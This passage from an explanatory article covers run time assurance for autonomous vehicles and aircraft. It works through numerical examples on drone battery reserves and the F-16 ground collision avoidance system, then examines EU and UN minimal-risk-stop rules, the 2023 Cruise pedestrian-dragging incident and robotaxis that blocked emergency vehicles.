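| 40 m | 18.3 m | −0.25 m/s² |
| 30 m | 8.3 m | −1.75 m/s² |
| 21.7 m | 0 | −3 m/s² |

If the planner commands a steady speed at 30 metres, the controller substitutes the nearest permitted command, gentle braking at 1.75 m/s². With α at 2 instead of 0.5, the controller wouldn't intervene at that distance, but it would have to brake harder later. If a gust pushes the drone past the edge, no command satisfies the inequality, and the designer needs a slack variable, as with any other hard limit.

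For most vehicles, nobody can write h this simply. Instead, *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) has the controller simulate the vehicle's path some way ahead. The method requires that the smallest margin along that path stay positive and that the path end in a region where a known backup can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely.

### How much charge to keep for the way home

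For a drone on a long task, the backup is often the flight home, and the monitor must ensure the battery has enough charge for it. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* applies the same idea to cars. Before the car obeys a high-level command, its monitor checks whether the car could still finish the mission afterward, including whether enough of the budget would remain.

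Suppose a drone's flight home uses 30% of its battery on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points because of wind and temperature. If it turns back at 30%, it will run out of charge on half its flights. If the amount needed follows a normal distribution, keeping the chance of a shortfall to one in a thousand requires a reserve of 3.09 standard deviations above the average:

30 + 3.09 × 4 = 42.4%

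Keeping a reserve reduces the time the drone can work. If the flight out also uses 30% of the battery, the drone arrives with 70%. If it then uses 2 percentage points a minute, it can work for the times below.

| Allowed chance of a shortfall | Turn back at | Working time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 30.0% | 20.0 minutes |
| 1 in 10 | 35.1% | 17.4 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 39.3% | 15.3 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 42.4% | 13.8 minutes |
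| 1 in 1,000,000 | 49.0% | 10.5 minutes |

Keeping enough reserve to hold the chance of a shortfall to one in a thousand takes about six minutes, or 31%, off the drone's working time. Making a shortfall another thousand times less likely takes off only 3.3 more minutes. If better forecasting cut the standard deviation from 4 points to 2, the drone could turn back at 36.2% and work three minutes longer at the same risk.

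These figures depend on the far end of the normal curve, where real data are scarce. Suppose one flight in a hundred meets a headwind that raises the average requirement to 45%. A drone that turns back at 42.4% will run short on about 0.8% of all flights, eight times as often as intended. To restore the rate of one in a thousand, it has to turn back at about 50%, and so loses nearly four more minutes.

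A drone that measures the wind as it flies needs a larger energy reserve only on windy days. *A decision-making framework for safe operations of unmanned aerial vehicles* proposes that the drone recalculate the risk of its remaining route during the flight. It can then land, shorten or re-plan its mission, or switch to a different one.

### Why a fighter's veto waits

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, and on the third call the aircraft rolled upright and pulled itself out of the dive. It was then less than 3,000 feet above the ground, a distance it would have fallen in little more than three seconds at the average speed of its descent.

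Hobbs and colleagues give this as an example of run time assurance in which the primary controller is a person. The monitor and backup belong to the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began to install in F-16s in 2014. Its designers worked to three requirements, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not impede the mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

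On the second, Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighters, says the system should activate only when it has to.

Preventing collisions comes last because almost no flight is heading for one. Suppose one flight in 100,000 would hit the ground without the system, and the system takes over needlessly on one flight in 1,000. It then makes 100 needless interventions for every useful one. If 1% of the needless ones cause a crash, for instance by pulling the aircraft up into another one, the system destroys as many aircraft as it saves.

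The second requirement explains why the system acts late. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive steeply on purpose. In a simplified model, an aircraft flying at 200 m/s takes 1.5 seconds to roll upright and then pulls up along a circle with a radius of one kilometre.

| Angle of dive | Height lost while rolling | Height lost while pulling up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 52 m | 15 m | 67 m |
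| 45° | 212 m | 293 m | 505 m |
| 60° | 260 m | 500 m | 760 m |

A fixed minimum height of 760 metres would cover all three dives but would stop pilots from training at low level. A monitor that calculates the height needed for each dive lets a pilot in a shallow descent go below 100 metres, and takes over only after a pilot in control would normally have pulled up. When two pilots lost consciousness in separate incidents in 2020, the system engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground, according to Popular Science. Both pilots came round during the pull-up and helped finish the recovery.

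The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by F-16 manufacturer Lockheed Martin, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, so the second count may be more recent. These counts are more convincing than a count of drones that turned back would be, because a steep dive with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have ended in a crash. The laboratory also says that 75% of F-16 fatalities happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of these. Together, these figures imply that it could prevent nearly three quarters of F-16 deaths, but this is an estimate by one of the system's backers.

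### When crews switch the veto off

Auto GCAS has a pilot override, as Defence Blog notes. An override is useful if the monitor is wrong, but it also means the system protects only pilots who leave it on. A pilot who has lost several practice runs to needless pull-ups has a reason to turn it off.

A veto that acts later can save more lives than one with a larger margin, because crews are less likely to switch it off. Suppose a late version prevents 95% of collisions and crews always leave it on. An earlier version would prevent 99% if left on, but its needless interventions lead crews to switch it off on one flight in ten, so it prevents only 89%. The earlier version is better only if crews switch it off on fewer than about 4% of flights. The break-even point is probably lower in practice, because crews are most likely to switch it off for low flying, which is when they need it most.

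A driverless car or drone has no crew to turn off its veto, but after too many complaints about unfinished trips, its operator can loosen the veto's threshold, which has much the same effect.

### Where a driverless car should stop

An F-16 is safe once it is climbing away from the ground with a pilot who is awake, but a car has to stop somewhere. European rules call the stopped state a *minimal risk condition* and the manoeuvre that leads to it a *minimal risk manoeuvre*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines the condition as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash".

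Under this regulation, a fully automated vehicle must perform the manoeuvre if a failure prevents it from driving or if it reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, such as heavy snow. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² unless the failure is severe, and to stop in the safest possible place given the traffic and the road. From 50 km/h, braking at that rate takes about 24 metres. The vehicle may set off again only after its own checks or an operator have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026, and ERTICO reports that the new text adds detailed requirements for cars that park themselves.

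In June 2026, the United Nations' vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They are not yet binding. Under a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the main regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

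The UN drafts use a slightly weaker term, "mitigated risk condition". According to proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules specify when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how it should do so or where it should end up. It could stop in its lane, stop on the shoulder, leave the motorway or drive to the nearest parking space. In April 2026 SAE, an engineering standards body, argued that the text therefore does not require manufacturers to report a car that reaches the condition in an unsafe place, and does not define an unsafe place, as recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

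National rules differ most on what happens after the stop. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) compares several of them. In Germany, a remote operator can suggest a different manoeuvre if the stranded car requests one. In Switzerland, only a driver on the spot may move a car that can't move off by itself. The United States relies on voluntary self-assessment by manufacturers, although the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Notice and Request for Comment* has asked the public about one of the UN drafts. China told a UN working party in January 2026 that its national regulation builds on that draft and adds more detail, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

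### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her too, and she fell underneath it. According to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, the taxi stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) before stopping for good.

The taxi was carrying out its safety routine when it dragged her. It had detected a person, but Fortune (2024) reports that its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause a second crash. Cruise recalled the software in November 2023, writing in a description quoted by NHTSA that the car might pull out of traffic "instead of remaining stationary". ABC7 News' *NHTSA* (2024) reports that the recall covered all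 950 of Cruise's cars, that California revoked the company's licence to carry passengers without a driver, and that Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty for failing to report the crash fully. Cruise's first written report had left out the dragging.

A car faces the same decision under European rules. After an accident, it must aim to stop and then to reach a minimal risk condition in the safest possible place, which may be the kerb or the spot where it stopped.

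Comparing the risks of waiting and moving shows how sure the car has to be before it moves. Suppose that waiting in the lane carries a 0.5% chance of a second crash, that waiting at the kerb carries none, and that dragging someone is as bad as a second crash. The car should then pull over only if the chance that someone is underneath is below 0.5%. After a gentle bump between two cars, that chance is far lower. After a collision with a pedestrian, it might be 20%. Even if the car is 95% sure that it had a side impact, and the only alternative is that it hit a pedestrian, the chance that someone is underneath is 5% of 20%, or 1%, so the car should stay where it is.

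A monitor can pass every check on its backup manoeuvre and still do harm if it misjudges the situation. The safe state also varies between vehicles. Rising is safe for a submersible in open water but not under an ice shelf. A drone that stops in mid-air still uses its battery, and it can land safely only if nobody is below.

### Stops that blocked other people

Even when a car stops without hitting anyone, it can do harm by being in the way. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, collected public reports of such cases:

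- In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of North Beach. They blocked the traffic lanes and couldn't move out of the way.
- In Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over because of severe weather, and partly blocked traffic, including a ramp.
- In 2025, a food delivery robot got in the way of a fire engine.
- In Austin in 2026, a driverless car stopped in the road near a shooting that left three people dead and 14 in hospital. It blocked an ambulance crew until emergency workers steered it away by hand.

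The reports don't show how often this happens per mile, or whether anyone died because of a delay. Tandon and colleagues also include the Cruise collision and blame the car's sudden stop for making the harm worse, but according to NHTSA, the car dragged the woman after it started moving again.

The Austin car may well have met the European definition of a minimal risk condition, which covers only the risk of a crash. Minimising that risk does not require a planner to leave room for an ambulance. Other parts of the regulation do require the car to consider surrounding traffic when choosing where to stop, and to interact safely with emergency workers, so a stop like this might still break the rules.

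The North Beach case also shows that two cars stopped side by side may block a street even if one alone would leave room to pass. Checking each car separately won't detect this, and a fault or storm that stops one car is likely to stop others nearby. Kröger and Brettin mention "concerted" manoeuvres, in which several vehicles coordinate where they stop.

### How long the car has to wait

Kröger and Brettin stress that a minimal risk condition is only the least risky state available at the time. It is not necessarily safe, and staying in it may become dangerous. They cite earlier work on judging such stops by how often they happen, how risky the position is and how quickly someone resolves them.

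Suppose a car on a motorway has a failing sensor. It can stop in its lane, where the chance of another vehicle hitting it is 0.02% a minute, or drive for another half minute to the shoulder, where the chance is 0.002% a minute. Driving with the fault carries a 0.2% crash risk a minute, so getting to the shoulder adds a 0.1% risk of a crash.

| Time until help arrives | Total risk, stopping in the lane | Total risk, driving to the shoulder |
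|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| 20 minutes | 0.40% | 0.14% |
| 60 minutes | 1.20% | 0.22% |

With these invented numbers, the car should stop in its lane at once if help will come within about five and a half minutes. Otherwise it should drive on to the shoulder despite the risk, much as a defective drone may do better to fly on than to turn back. If the brakes are failing instead of a sensor, the extra half minute of driving could be far more dangerous, and stopping in the lane could be better even if help takes an hour.

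How long the car waits depends largely on a remote operator, who has to work out what went wrong, check the surroundings and decide whether the car can move. The European rules let the operator ask the car to move itself to a better place nearby, at up to 6 km/h, if that is safe, but they don't let the operator drive it. At that speed, the car takes 30 seconds to travel 50 metres, a move that would probably have been enough to let the Austin ambulance past.

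Kröger and Brettin expect operators to make mistakes, at least at first. An operator may be watching several cars at once and may have to act suddenly after hours with nothing to do. They found no rule for how to get the car off the road if the fault can't be fixed on the spot. Their list of nearly 30 reasons for a stop includes losing the radio connection, which also prevents the car from receiving the operator's request to move.
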